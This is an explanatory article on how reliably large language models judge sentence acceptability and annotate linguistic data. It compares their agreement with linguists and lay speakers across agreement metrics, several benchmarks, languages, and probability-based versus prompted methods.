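# How reliable large language models are as annotators and analysts in theoretical linguistics

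## What linguists judge and annotate, and how agreement is measured

Theoretical linguistics studies what speakers know about their language, including which strings of words are sentences, how the words group together, and how the grouping affects meaning. Much of the evidence comes from linguists' own judgments of sentences, the judgments of other speakers, and text annotated by hand, which is slow and takes training. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce the same kinds of judgments and labels in seconds, and researchers now use them as annotators and sometimes in place of human speakers. How reliable the results are depends on the task and on how "reliable" is defined.

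One of a linguist's tasks is to judge whether a sentence is well formed. "It seems to him that Kim solved the problem" is ordinary English, but "He seems to that Kim solved the problem" is not, though it uses nearly the same words. Both come from a set of sentences that Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) used to test ChatGPT in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*. Linguists print an asterisk before a sentence they find bad and a question mark before a doubtful one, and a theory of English has to explain why the sentences with asterisks are bad.

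Annotators also assign structures to sentences. In "She saw the man with the telescope", the phrase "with the telescope" may go with "saw", so that she is looking through the telescope, or with "the man", so that he is carrying it. An annotator decides which words belong together and records the decision, usually as a tree.

Linguists also label the meaning or function of a word or phrase in context. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) use the English word "like" as one of their tests in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*. In "I don't really like skype" it is a verb. In "the guy was like no no no" it introduces reported speech, and in "my friends have got like nose rings and stuff" it highlights what follows or makes it less exact. The annotator reads the surrounding conversation and picks a label from a fixed list. More ambitious schemes, such as Abstract Meaning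 Representation, represent the meaning of a whole sentence as a graph.

### Acceptability and grammaticality

Linguists traditionally call judgments of well-formedness "grammaticality judgments". Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, argue that this name is misleading. They understand a grammar as a mental system closed to conscious inspection, so speakers cannot report what it allows. Speakers can report acceptability, or how good or bad a sentence sounds, which Schütze and Sprouse compare to perceptions such as loudness or pain. Linguists infer grammaticality, or whether the grammar allows the sentence, from acceptability and other evidence.

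A sentence's grammaticality may not match how acceptable it sounds to speakers. An old example, which Qiu and colleagues repeat, is "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". A patient reader can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. English lets a clause like "the dog chased" modify a noun, and nothing obvious in the rule forbids putting one such clause inside another. Yet people find the result very hard to understand. The sentence may be grammatical but overtax memory, or it may simply be ungrammatical, and asking more speakers how it sounds will not settle which explanation is right.

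Length, plausibility, rare words and style also affect acceptability. Linguists usually control for them with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect. For example, "Thomas tried to stop the thief" is fine, while "Thomas tried to have stopped the thief" is marginal. Both sentences mention Thomas, the thief and an attempt, so the form of the infinitive probably explains the difference. Corpora cannot easily replace such judgments. Schütze and Sprouse point out that an acceptable sentence may be missing from even an enormous corpus because it is rare, and an unacceptable one may appear because somebody made a mistake.

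### Ways of asking for a judgment

In the simplest task, speakers judge whether a sentence is acceptable, yes or no. This is quick, but two speakers who find a sentence equally acceptable may still answer differently because they draw the line between yes and no in different places. Speakers can give finer judgments on a Likert scale, typically from 1 (least acceptable) to 7 (most acceptable). People use such scales differently, and some never go below 3, so researchers usually convert each rating to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that person's average rating.

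Magnitude estimation was meant to be a better method. The experimenter gives a reference sentence a value of 100 ("Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?" is a popular choice) and asks participants to rate other sentences in proportion, so that one twice as acceptable gets 200. But Schütze and Sprouse describe experiments in which participants failed to make these ratio comparisons, perhaps because acceptability has no zero point. Participants seem instead to have treated the task as a rating scale with no upper limit.

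In a forced-choice task, the participant sees both sentences of a pair and picks the better one. This method is the most sensitive to differences and the closest to how syntacticians usually argue. It doesn't directly show how acceptable either sentence is, since both may be very good or both very bad. Likewise, a model that picks the better sentence nearly every time may still call the worse one acceptable when it appears alone.

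### Models and prompts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A base model has had only this training. It continues text and may not answer a question, but it assigns a probability to any string of words, and researchers can read that probability directly. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and good responses to them, so that it answers when asked. A reasoning model has also been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Zero-shot prompting gives any of these models instructions and the item to judge, and few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning continues its training on labelled examples of one task. Tichý and colleagues stress that with prompting the instructions become part of what a test measures: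 rewording a category or adding an example can change the score, so a result applies to a particular model under a particular prompt.

### Scoring an annotator

Researchers score an annotator by comparing its labels with a gold standard, the labels experts have assigned. Accuracy, the share of items on which the two match, is easy to understand but can easily mislead. Suppose an expert and a model each sort 100 sentences into acceptable and unacceptable. The counts below come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), with linguistic labels in place of the original "yes" and "no".

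| | Model: acceptable | Model: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: acceptable | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Expert: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two agree on 85 sentences, so accuracy is 85%, which is lower than the 90% a program would score by answering "acceptable" every time.

Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that were right. The model labeled 15 sentences unacceptable and the expert agreed on 5, so precision is 0.33. Recall is the share of the expert's cases that the model found, here 5 out of 10, or 0.50. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is 0.40 for "unacceptable" and 0.91 for "acceptable". Macro F1, here 0.66, is the average of the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight, so good results on a common label do not hide failure on a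 rare one.

Cohen's kappa takes a different route and asks how much of the agreement goes beyond chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the reasoning. Let A<sub>o</sub> be the observed agreement and A<sub>e</sub> the agreement one would expect if each annotator kept to their usual proportions of labels but handed them out at random. Then

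κ = (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − A<sub>e</sub>).

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the table, both annotators would say "acceptable" by chance on 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of the sentences and "unacceptable" on 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so A<sub>e</sub> is 0.78. Kappa is therefore 0.07 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The program that always answers "acceptable" gets exactly 0. Artstein and Poesio calculate that when each annotator uses one label 95% of the time, chance yields 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is worse than chance.

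Kappa depends on how common each label is. Shankar and Bangdiwala give another table, with the two labels about equally common, in which agreement is again 85% but kappa is 0.70. They regard this dependence as a defect and recommend a different statistic. For linguistic work this criticism seems overstated, because the rare label is often the one the linguist cares about, and a low kappa is a sign that the annotator may be missing it. Still, comparing kappas from two datasets requires looking at the proportions of labels in each.

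### Three senses of "reliable"

All these scores measure agreement. When people call an annotator reliable, they may mean that it agrees with experts, that it gives the same answer when shown the same item again (repeatability), or that its answers measure what the theory is about (validity). A syntactician's theory is about the grammar in speakers' heads rather than, for example, sentence length. These terms are not used consistently, and statisticians often use "validity" for agreement with a gold standard, so it is safer to say which sense is meant.

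An annotator can have one of these qualities without the others. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. When Tichý and colleagues varied the temperature on the "like" task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels from run to run at the two lowest settings, but its labels were of lower quality. GLM-5.1's labels varied slightly between runs and matched the experts' on 86 to 88% of items. Agreement does not establish validity either, because two witnesses, as Artstein and Poesio put it, may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

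### The human yardstick

Experts supply the gold standard, so the quality of their judgments matters. Syntacticians have mostly gathered judgments informally, relying on their own and those of a few colleagues about a few examples, and critics have long suspected that linguists' theories bias what they judge acceptable. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) tested this practice on a large scale. They found 111 articles published from 2001 to 2010 in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax, that dealt mainly with American English syntax and relied on informal judgments. From these they randomly selected 150 sentences marked with an asterisk or question mark. They paired each with a more acceptable counterpart, taking 119 from the articles and constructing the other 31 from the surrounding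 discussion. They then prepared eight versions of every pair so that the result wouldn't depend on one choice of words.

Some of the contrasts were repeats, and the published article reports on 296 sentence types, which make 148 pairs. This set has since become a standard test for language models. Qiu and colleagues count 2,355 different sentences in it.

Sprouse and colleagues recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks: magnitude estimation, a seven-point scale and forced choice. For each contrast, they checked whether participants preferred the same sentence as the linguists had. Participants agreed with the linguists on 85% to 99% of contrasts, depending on the task and the statistics. Both extremes come from magnitude estimation. The average difference matched the linguists' preference in 99% of contrasts, and it was also statistically significant in 85% when the analysis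 allowed for variation among both people and sentences. The researchers prefer the figure of 95%, which comes from forced choice under the stricter kind of analysis and has a margin of error of between five and six percentage points. They favor forced choice because it resembles the way syntacticians collect judgments and is the least likely of the three tasks to miss a real difference.

This well-known figure covers only English, and only plain acceptability judgments, which the researchers estimate at 48% of the English data in the journal. Another 38% are judgments about whether two expressions can refer to the same person or about which readings a sentence allows, and the experiment did not test these.

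Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP Judgments*, repeated the exercise on 100 other contrasts from the same journal and years. Participants significantly agreed with the linguists on 92 contrasts using a rating scale and 92 in forced choice, but on only 89 in both. In forced choice, they significantly disagreed on two. If anything, these numbers overstate agreement, since the researchers excluded participants who sided with the published judgment less than 60% of the time in forced choice.

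Sprouse and colleagues suggest that a 5% divergence is tolerable as a starting point, because experimental psychology accepts a 5% risk of error in its significance tests. Mahowald and colleagues correctly reply that the two figures aren't comparable. The threshold in psychology limits the risk of a false positive in each test, and many results have p-values far below it, whereas a 5% divergence means that one published judgment in twenty fails to hold up, with no indication of which. They calculate that the average article, with 33 English examples, contains 1.64 doubtful ones.

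Individual speakers often disagree with linguists' judgments even when the group as a whole agrees with them. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) grouped the contrasts in the 2013 forced-choice data by type of construction. About 93% of individual choices matched the published judgment for a typical type, compared with about 80% for ellipsis (sentences that leave out repeated material). A model that matches the linguists every time therefore fails to reproduce the variation among speakers.

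People's judgments are fairly repeatable. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, collected judgments on one pair for each of the 150 original contrasts, distracted the participants with a picture puzzle, and asked again. In forced choice, the group's verdict changed for 13 of the 150 pairs when the same people did the second round and for 15 when new people did. On the rating scale, it changed for 11 and 17 pairs, respectively. With the full sample, some preferences gained or lost significance, but none reversed. The same people were retested within one sitting, however, so we can infer little from their results about stability over weeks or months.

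Labels for structure and function can also be wrong. Tichý and colleagues had models sort 318 English "-ing" clauses into three types. When they rechecked the disagreements, they found 2 errors and 15 arguable cases in their own gold labels. With that many doubtful labels, the last few percentage points of accuracy mean very little.

Validity is the hardest of the three to establish, and counting how often linguists and lay speakers agree does not help much. The 2013 experiment tested a contrast from a published article that had starred "There is likely a man to appear" and accepted "There is likely to appear a man". Participants preferred the starred sentence in all three tasks. Perhaps theory had biased the linguist's judgment, or perhaps the participants, reading silently and without the intended intonation, misparsed one of the sentences. Sprouse and colleagues insist that comparing the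 two groups' judgments cannot show which explanation is right, and that even where the groups agree, both may be responding to something other than grammar. The only solution they see is to take the contrasts one at a time, list what might have misled each group, and vary those factors. They knew of no study that had done so for the cases where the groups disagreed.

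## Asking models to judge sentences from the syntax literature

Syntax articles contain thousands of sentences that linguists have already judged. A researcher can give the same sentences to a model and count how often its judgments match the linguists'. The 148 contrasts that Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida took from *Linguistic Inquiry* suit this purpose well because several hundred lay speakers have judged them too, and a model's score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

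### How the test works

Qiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT all three tasks from the 2013 experiment. For forced choice, they asked ChatGPT to act as a linguist, showed it a pair of sentences, and told it to reply only "sentence 1" or "sentence 2". For magnitude estimation, they gave it the reference sentence and its score of 100, then six practice sentences, some of them scrambled ("The dog small the is cat species of big"), and finally the test sentence.

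Each session contained one test item. The human participants had worked through surveys of 50 items, but in earlier projects ChatGPT had sometimes stopped following its instructions partway through a long session. Using a new session for each item also keeps one answer from influencing the next. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers ran every item 50 times, which produced 59,200 answers in the forced-choice task. They excluded 709 that didn't follow the instructions, for instance by calling both sentences equally good.

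However, 50 runs show how consistently one system answers and are not equivalent to judgments from 50 speakers. Repeating the runs is much like asking one person the same question 50 times and wiping their memory in between.

A model may also favor whichever sentence comes first. Qiu and colleagues put the better sentence first in four of the eight versions of each contrast and second in the other four. This balances the order across each contrast, but each pair always appeared in the same order, so a single pair's result can't distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a sentence. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in *Explain-then-Process* by presenting every pair in both orders, and a third time in random order, and averaging the results. They used pairs because, in preliminary tests with single sentences, models tended to call everything acceptable.

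### ChatGPT on the 148 contrasts

Qiu and colleagues used the ChatGPT version "dated Feb 13" but don't give the year. A reader complained about this in a comment on *Grammatical intuition of ChatGPT*, a Language Log post about the journal version of May 2025. Liu and Reiter identify the model as GPT-3.5, so the results describe an early system.

A contrast counts as agreement if the model significantly prefers the sentence that linguists prefer. Between 73% and 95% of contrasts meet this criterion, depending more on the statistical test than on the task.

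| Task | ChatGPT, one-tailed test | ChatGPT, mixed model | Lay speakers, one-tailed test | Lay speakers, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 91% | 73% | 92% | 86% |
| Seven-point scale | 95% | 75% | 93% | 87% |
| Forced choice | 88% | 89% | 94% | 91% |

On the seven-point scale, ChatGPT agrees with linguists slightly more than lay speakers do by one test and much less by the other. The simpler test compares 400 pooled ratings of the better sentences (eight versions, 50 runs each) with 400 of the worse ones. With so many ratings, a strong preference in a few versions can make the whole contrast significant. The other test, a mixed model, also takes into account how much the versions differ. ChatGPT's lower figures on that test therefore probably mean that its preferences depended more on the wording than lay speakers' did. This matters because syntacticians make claims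 about constructions rather than particular sentences.

The overall figure of 89%, or 131 of 148 contrasts, is the forced-choice result under the mixed model. Qiu and colleagues chose this combination of task and model because Sprouse and colleagues had preferred it. The comparable human figure is 91%, which Qiu and colleagues got by reanalyzing the 2013 data with current software. The original article reported 95%. ChatGPT and lay speakers differ by only two percentage points, but their misses are of different kinds. In 15 of its 17 misses, ChatGPT leaned toward the sentence that linguists consider worse. Lay speakers missed 13 contrasts, and in 9 of these they leaned toward the sentence that linguists consider better, but not strongly enough to count.

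It is hard to imagine a person making some of ChatGPT's errors. It chose "The teacher spoke together after class" over "The teacher and principal spoke together after class" more than 90% of the time, while over 90% of the human participants chose the second sentence. It made equally lopsided errors on "Who asked who the hell out?" and a handful of other sentences. Qiu and colleagues could find nothing that these sentences had in common.

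Errors like these also explain why ChatGPT's answers correlated well with people's on the two rating tasks (0.69 and 0.72) but only modestly in forced choice (0.39). Ratings correlate if ChatGPT and people both rate ordinary sentences above strange ones across the whole set, while forced-choice results correlate only if the same pairs are easy or hard for both.

### Newer models, binding and quantifiers

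Liu and Reiter repeated the forced-choice task with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used all 1,184 pairs, again with 50 runs per pair. Most of the models chose the sentence linguists preferred more often than lay speakers did, who chose it about 93% of the time for a typical type of construction.

The scoring key is the judgment published in *Linguistic Inquiry*, so a model that scores above the crowd agrees with linguists more than lay speakers do. It doesn't necessarily know English better than they do. A high score may please someone who wants a second opinion on a sentence that a textbook marks as unacceptable, but someone who wants to predict how speakers will respond should be worried if the model scores higher than the speakers themselves. Liu and Reiter interpret the high scores as a tendency toward "over-acceptance", but this can't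 be right, because a forced choice gives the model no way to accept both sentences.

To compare models with people, Liu and Reiter used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift one set of accuracy rates to turn it into another. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and they treat 0.10 or more as a substantial difference. Across construction types, Llama was closest to the human rates, at 0.019, and Claude was furthest, at 0.042, because its accuracy was so often near 100%. A weakness of the measure is that it ignores which sentences produced the rates, so two judges who fail equally often on entirely different sentences are at distance 0.

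All five models did worst on binding, the rules that determine which noun phrase a pronoun, or a reflexive such as "himself", can refer to. In "Jack said that Bill blamed himself", the reflexive must refer to Bill. "Jack said that Sally blamed himself" is unacceptable because "himself" can't refer to Jack, who is in a different clause, or to Sally, whose gender doesn't match. The models' worst binding pair was "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Jack is asking for permission, so he would be the one taking care, and only "himself" fits.

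Liu and Reiter suggest that the models linked the reflexive to the nearest name. It seems at least as likely that the models had learned how "ask" usually behaves. The understood subject after "Jack asked Sally to" is normally Sally, as in "Jack asked Sally to leave", but "to be allowed" makes it Jack. Both explanations predict the same mistake, so telling them apart would take further pairs.

The models also differ from people on quantifiers, which are words like "all" and "every". One contrast pairs "The men seem to have all eaten supper" with "All the men seem to have all eaten supper", which has one "all" too many. The four newer models were 0.11 to 0.14 away from the human rates on quantifiers, about as far as on binding (0.11 to 0.12). But some of them chose the linguists' sentence more often than people did and did badly on only a few items, so the large distance does not mean that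 they were inaccurate overall.

Neither finding is based on much data. Only 7 of the 148 contrasts are about binding and only 3 are about quantifiers, so a single odd contrast can completely change the result for quantifiers. Two language models and one doctoral student sorted the contrasts into categories, and 49 ended up in "other".

### What the prompt changes

Liu and Reiter also tried three prompts. The first, which they sent to all the models, came from the earlier ChatGPT study. It opened with "Dear ChatGPT" and asked the model to act as a linguist. The second addressed the model as a participant in an experiment and cut the instructions to a few lines. The third split this short version between the system prompt, which sets up the model's task, and the user's message. The choice of prompt made little difference. Llama's distance from the human rates stayed between 0.015 and 0.020,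 and Claude's between 0.042 and 0.052.

Telling the model about the grammar of the sentences matters much more. Scheinberg and colleagues picked out the types of English minimal pair on which GPT-4o did worst. They had a strong model write a short beginner's explanation of each phenomenon, which they added to GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76% with an explanation of an irrelevant phenomenon and 90% with the relevant one. With all the explanations at once, it was only 78%, apparently because the model had trouble finding the rule it needed.

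One of their examples shows how a model can go wrong while reasoning about a sentence. "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is acceptable because "ever" falls within the scope of "only", whereas "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is unacceptable because "ever" falls outside it. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason through the pair, the model paraphrased both sentences in a way that lost this difference in scope, noted that each contained "only" and "ever", declared both grammatical, and chose the unacceptable one as clearer.

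Putting a grammatical rule in the prompt is sensible for an annotator who already trusts the rule, but it defeats the purpose for a syntactician who wants to know whether a contrast between sentences is real. The model then applies the theory that its judgment was supposed to test.

### Pairs on which speakers reject the label

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, November 2026) compared Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna with individual human judges. The Gemini and GPT models are newer than any that Liu and Reiter used, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the successor to one they used. The English pairs came from BLiMP, a large set of automatically generated minimal pairs. For each of 348 of these pairs, about 20 people had chosen the more natural sentence.

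The researchers set some human judges aside and measured how often each model and the remaining judges agreed with the majority of those set aside. In forced choice, the models agreed with that majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, compared with 93% for a panel of five human judges and 87% for a single judge.

On 19 of the 348 pairs, however, at most half of the speakers had chosen the sentence that BLiMP labels as good. A careful linguist would want to know about these pairs. A single human judge caught 47% of them, and the models caught between 9% and 20%. For example, BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" as better than "James is apt to flee from". Half of the speakers disagreed, but no model's forced choice or separate ratings contradicted that label. The percentages are rough because there are only 19 such pairs, but high overall agreement can hide misses on any rare label.

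When the models rated each sentence separately, they flagged more of the doubtful English pairs, between 38% and 52%. But they also wrongly flagged many pairs that speakers had no trouble with.

### Languages other than English

Tang and Qu ran the same comparison on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. In forced choice, the models agreed with the majority on 90% to 92% of pairs, slightly less often than in English. They caught 38% to 46% of the pairs with a rejected label, which is closer than in English to the 50% that a single judge caught. In Dutch, where the human data were ratings of single sentences, the models caught 15% to 43%, compared with 49% for one rater per sentence. The weakness thus appears in all three languages, though its size varies.

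The language makes more difference when a model has to classify single sentences. *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on whether sentences in English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian were acceptable, without giving them worked examples. The answers were scored by accuracy and by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and, like kappa, is 0 for a judge who guesses at random. GPT-4o had an MCC of 0.67 to 0.68 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. In Japanese, its MCC was 0.41 on sentences from textbooks and handbooks but 0.66 on sentences from journal articles. In Russian, it was 0.44 on sentences from the linguistics literature and 0.54 on machine-generated ones.

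Accuracy alone would have hidden the poor result on the Japanese textbook sentences. GPT-4o judged 81% of them correctly, but about 83% of the sentences in that collection are acceptable, so a model that called every sentence acceptable would have done slightly better. Xing and colleagues also tried two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Neither was better overall than Qwen2.5-32B, though both are small, early reasoning models.

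Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on three constructions that syntacticians have long used as evidence for hierarchical structure. The models rated 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The first construction is the parasitic gap. "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" lacks an object after both "to" and "in", and the second gap is possible only because of the first. The second construction is the yes/no question, in which English moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front, as in "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" The third is across-the-board extraction. In "Which book did John read and Mary review?", the question phrase is the object of both verbs, and filling only one of the gaps makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "Which book did John read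 it and Mary review?"

In English, GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on essentially all the parasitic gaps and questions and on 83% of the across-the-board items. In Norwegian, its accuracy on the across-the-board items fell to 29%, and its ratings were off by 2 points on average on a scale that spans only 4 points. Llama 3's ratings were also much less accurate in Norwegian, where they were off by 1.86 points, compared with 0.5 in English.

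This drop is hard to interpret. Johnsen scored the models against the ratings he expected, always 1 or 5, and reports no ratings from Norwegian speakers, so errors in his expectations may explain part of the drop. For Norwegian questions, he gives GPT-4's accuracy as 78% in one place and 100% in another. He also lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" among the ungrammatical variants, but later says, surely correctly, that such sentences should generally count as well formed.

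The perfect English score on questions is also less impressive than it sounds. A proper test would use a bad sentence that moves the wrong auxiliary, such as "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" The bad sentence he prints, "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", leaves both auxiliaries in place and adds a third, so a model can reject it without identifying which one should move.

Linguists who study dialects or informal speech also have to worry that models may judge sentences by prescriptive norms. In Catasso's conference poster *Almost native (?)* (2026), 200 native speakers and five models rated 150 German sentences, presented in context, on a five-point scale. The models included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some sentences were clearly good or clearly bad, while others involved accepted variation within standard German or were typical of a region or social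 group. Models and speakers agreed on the clear cases. On the rest, the models tended to follow prescriptive norms, and they used the scale almost as if it had two points, especially for non-standard sentences. The abstract doesn't report how large these effects were, and all the models are now old.

A much larger test appears to have found the opposite. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had professional linguists write sentences in 30 languages, from English to Fijian and Dzongkha, that test grammatical phenomena English lacks. Over 50 models judged whether each sentence was correct. The best reached an MCC of only 0.36, and the typical error was to accept a sentence that was incorrect by the prescriptive standard.

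The two results may well be compatible. Catasso compared models with speakers on forms that many Germans recognize as regional or colloquial, whereas Burkert and colleagues compared them with the codified written standard on violations chosen for being hard to notice. A model could easily have learned the well-known rules of usage and still miss an obscure one. The score of 0.36 is also a poor measure of everyday reliability, because the researchers kept the sentences on which current models did worst. And models don't always prefer the normative form. In one of the Quebec French pairs, 92% of speakers chose the sentence with "copinages" as better written than the one with the English loan "plugs", while most of the models' judgments favored "plugs".

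### Could the answers be in the training data?

In any test on published sentences, the model may have been trained on the articles, asterisks included, and may be reproducing the published judgments instead of making its own.

A model certainly could have read the published judgments during training. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman's *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (2018), known as CoLA, collected 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications along with their authors' judgments, and anyone can download 9,594 of these with the labels attached. Xing and colleagues used this collection for English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that 14.4% of the sentences in CoLA's test set, whose labels are not public, occur word for word in C4, a large collection of web text used to train earlier models. Some of these matches are probably ordinary sentences that turned up by coincidence,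 and the count doesn't show whether the judgments appeared with the sentences.

*LingGym* (2025) offers indirect evidence, since its multiple-choice items don't ask for acceptability judgments. The items come from published grammars of individual languages, whose source files are openly available online. Models beat the chance level of 25% even when they saw only the raw sentences, with no translation or explanation, and larger models scored higher. The models must have learned something about these languages in training, but their scores were far from perfect.

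Several results count against the idea that models simply recall the published judgments. ChatGPT got the pair "There has been a man considered sick" and "There has been considered a man sick" backwards more than 90% of the time. Liu and Reiter list this pair among the examples from the journal, not the variants that Sprouse and colleagues wrote later, so a model that had memorized the journal's asterisk should have got it right. Newer models may have memorized more, but they too failed on binding pairs from the same public set. Johnsen changed the verbs and other words in his items to avoid textbook phrasing, and GPT-4 still did very well in English. On Japanese, GPT-4o scored higher on sentences from journal articles than on textbook sentences, even though textbook examples are presumably repeated more often and remembered better. This comparison is weak because nobody matched the two groups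 for difficulty.

The BLiMP results are more worrying because the 2026 models agreed with the labels even on pairs where speakers don't, as a model that had memorized the labels would. But a model that had learned standard English thoroughly without seeing BLiMP might do the same, and Tang and Qu did not try to separate the two explanations. M-GATE avoids this problem by keeping its sentences private, but those sentences are also much harder, so its low scores don't show how much contamination inflates scores on other benchmarks.

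This evidence rules out wholesale recall, but familiar examples may still give models a smaller advantage. The 2013 sentence set would allow a better test because it has eight versions of each contrast, most of them the researchers' own variants on a published example. If a model did clearly better on the published version than on the other seven, memory would be the likely reason. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Liu and Reiter report this comparison. The variants have also been public for years, so a test run now would need new ones.

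## Prompted answers compared with sentence probabilities

The judgments described so far came from asking a model a question. In an older method, a researcher gives the model a sentence and combines the probability of each word, given the words before it, into a probability for the whole sentence. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same model, and linguists disagree about which one to trust.

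### Scoring a sentence by its probability

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>N</sub>) = log P(w<sub>1</sub>) + log P(w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>) + … + log P(w<sub>N</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>N−1</sub>)

The vertical bar means "given". Real models work with pieces of words, but the calculation is the same. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the minimal pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" as an example. The probabilities below are invented, and their base-10 logarithms are in brackets.

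| Word | "Every child has studied" | "Every child have studied" |
|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.001 (−3) | 0.001 (−3) |
| child | 0.01 (−2) | 0.01 (−2) |
| has / have | 0.1 (−1) | 0.001 (−3) |
| studied | 0.001 (−3) | 0.001 (−3) |
| Sum of logarithms | −9 | −11 |

The difference of 2 means that the model gives the good sentence 100 times the probability of the bad one. Many papers report surprisal, which is the same figure with the sign reversed (here 9 and 11), so a higher surprisal means a less expected sentence.

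The sums alone are a poor measure of grammaticality, because every added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, which makes long sentences improbable even when they are well formed. Suppose the good sentence continues with "the history of the town", and these five words have an average log probability of −2. Its total falls to −19, well below the ungrammatical sentence's −11.

Rare words have a similar effect. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that "Cordelia went to the store" and "He went to the store" are both grammatical, but the first is less probable because people write "Cordelia" much less often than "he".

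Two corrections are common. Mean log probability divides the summed log probability by the number of words. In the invented example, this gives −2.25 for the short good sentence, −2.11 for the long one and −2.75 for the bad one, which correctly ranks the bad sentence last. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) also subtracts the logarithm of each word's overall frequency before averaging, so it measures how much the context raised or lowered the word's probability. Neither correction removes the effect of a sentence's content. A minimal pair controls for length, vocabulary and content together, if the two sentences differ in only one respect.

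### The dispute over 80 sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada prompted three OpenAI models to judge sentences. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement, adverb order, and nested clauses, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence.

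| Model | Date of test | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | November 2022 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | January 2023 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | February 2023 | 57.0% | 75.0% |

A model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 50%. The figures for text-davinci-003 imply that it was right about 95% of the time on grammatical sentences but only about one time in six on ungrammatical ones. None of the three models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

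The answers were also unstable. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. For text-davinci-002 on ungrammatical sentences, one answer did not help predict the next. Repetition averages out random variation but not a consistent bias. Taking the more frequent answer for each sentence made the bias toward "yes" worse, raising the share of "yes" from 74.7% to 85.0%.

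The researchers gave the same sentences to 80 native speakers, each of whom judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times. People and models did not differ significantly on the grammatical sentences. On the ungrammatical ones, people were much more accurate and more consistent than the models, and their consistency increased as the sentences were repeated. Some of this consistency may have come from remembering earlier answers, since a typical participant finished all the trials in about nine minutes.

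Dentella and colleagues argue that someone who has learned the past tense of "eat" will always reject "I eated an apple", and that fatigue or distraction cannot explain a model's lapses. They conclude that the models had not learned the relevant rules and cannot serve as theories of human language.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied that the test confused knowing a language with being able to talk about it. They paired each original sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. On this measure, the two davinci models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another.

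The human participants had trouble with center embedding too, with an accuracy of 47.1%, slightly below chance. One ungrammatical item began "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ended "was stolen later", but had no verb for "the athlete", such as "won".

The probabilities also tracked differences between individual sentences. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

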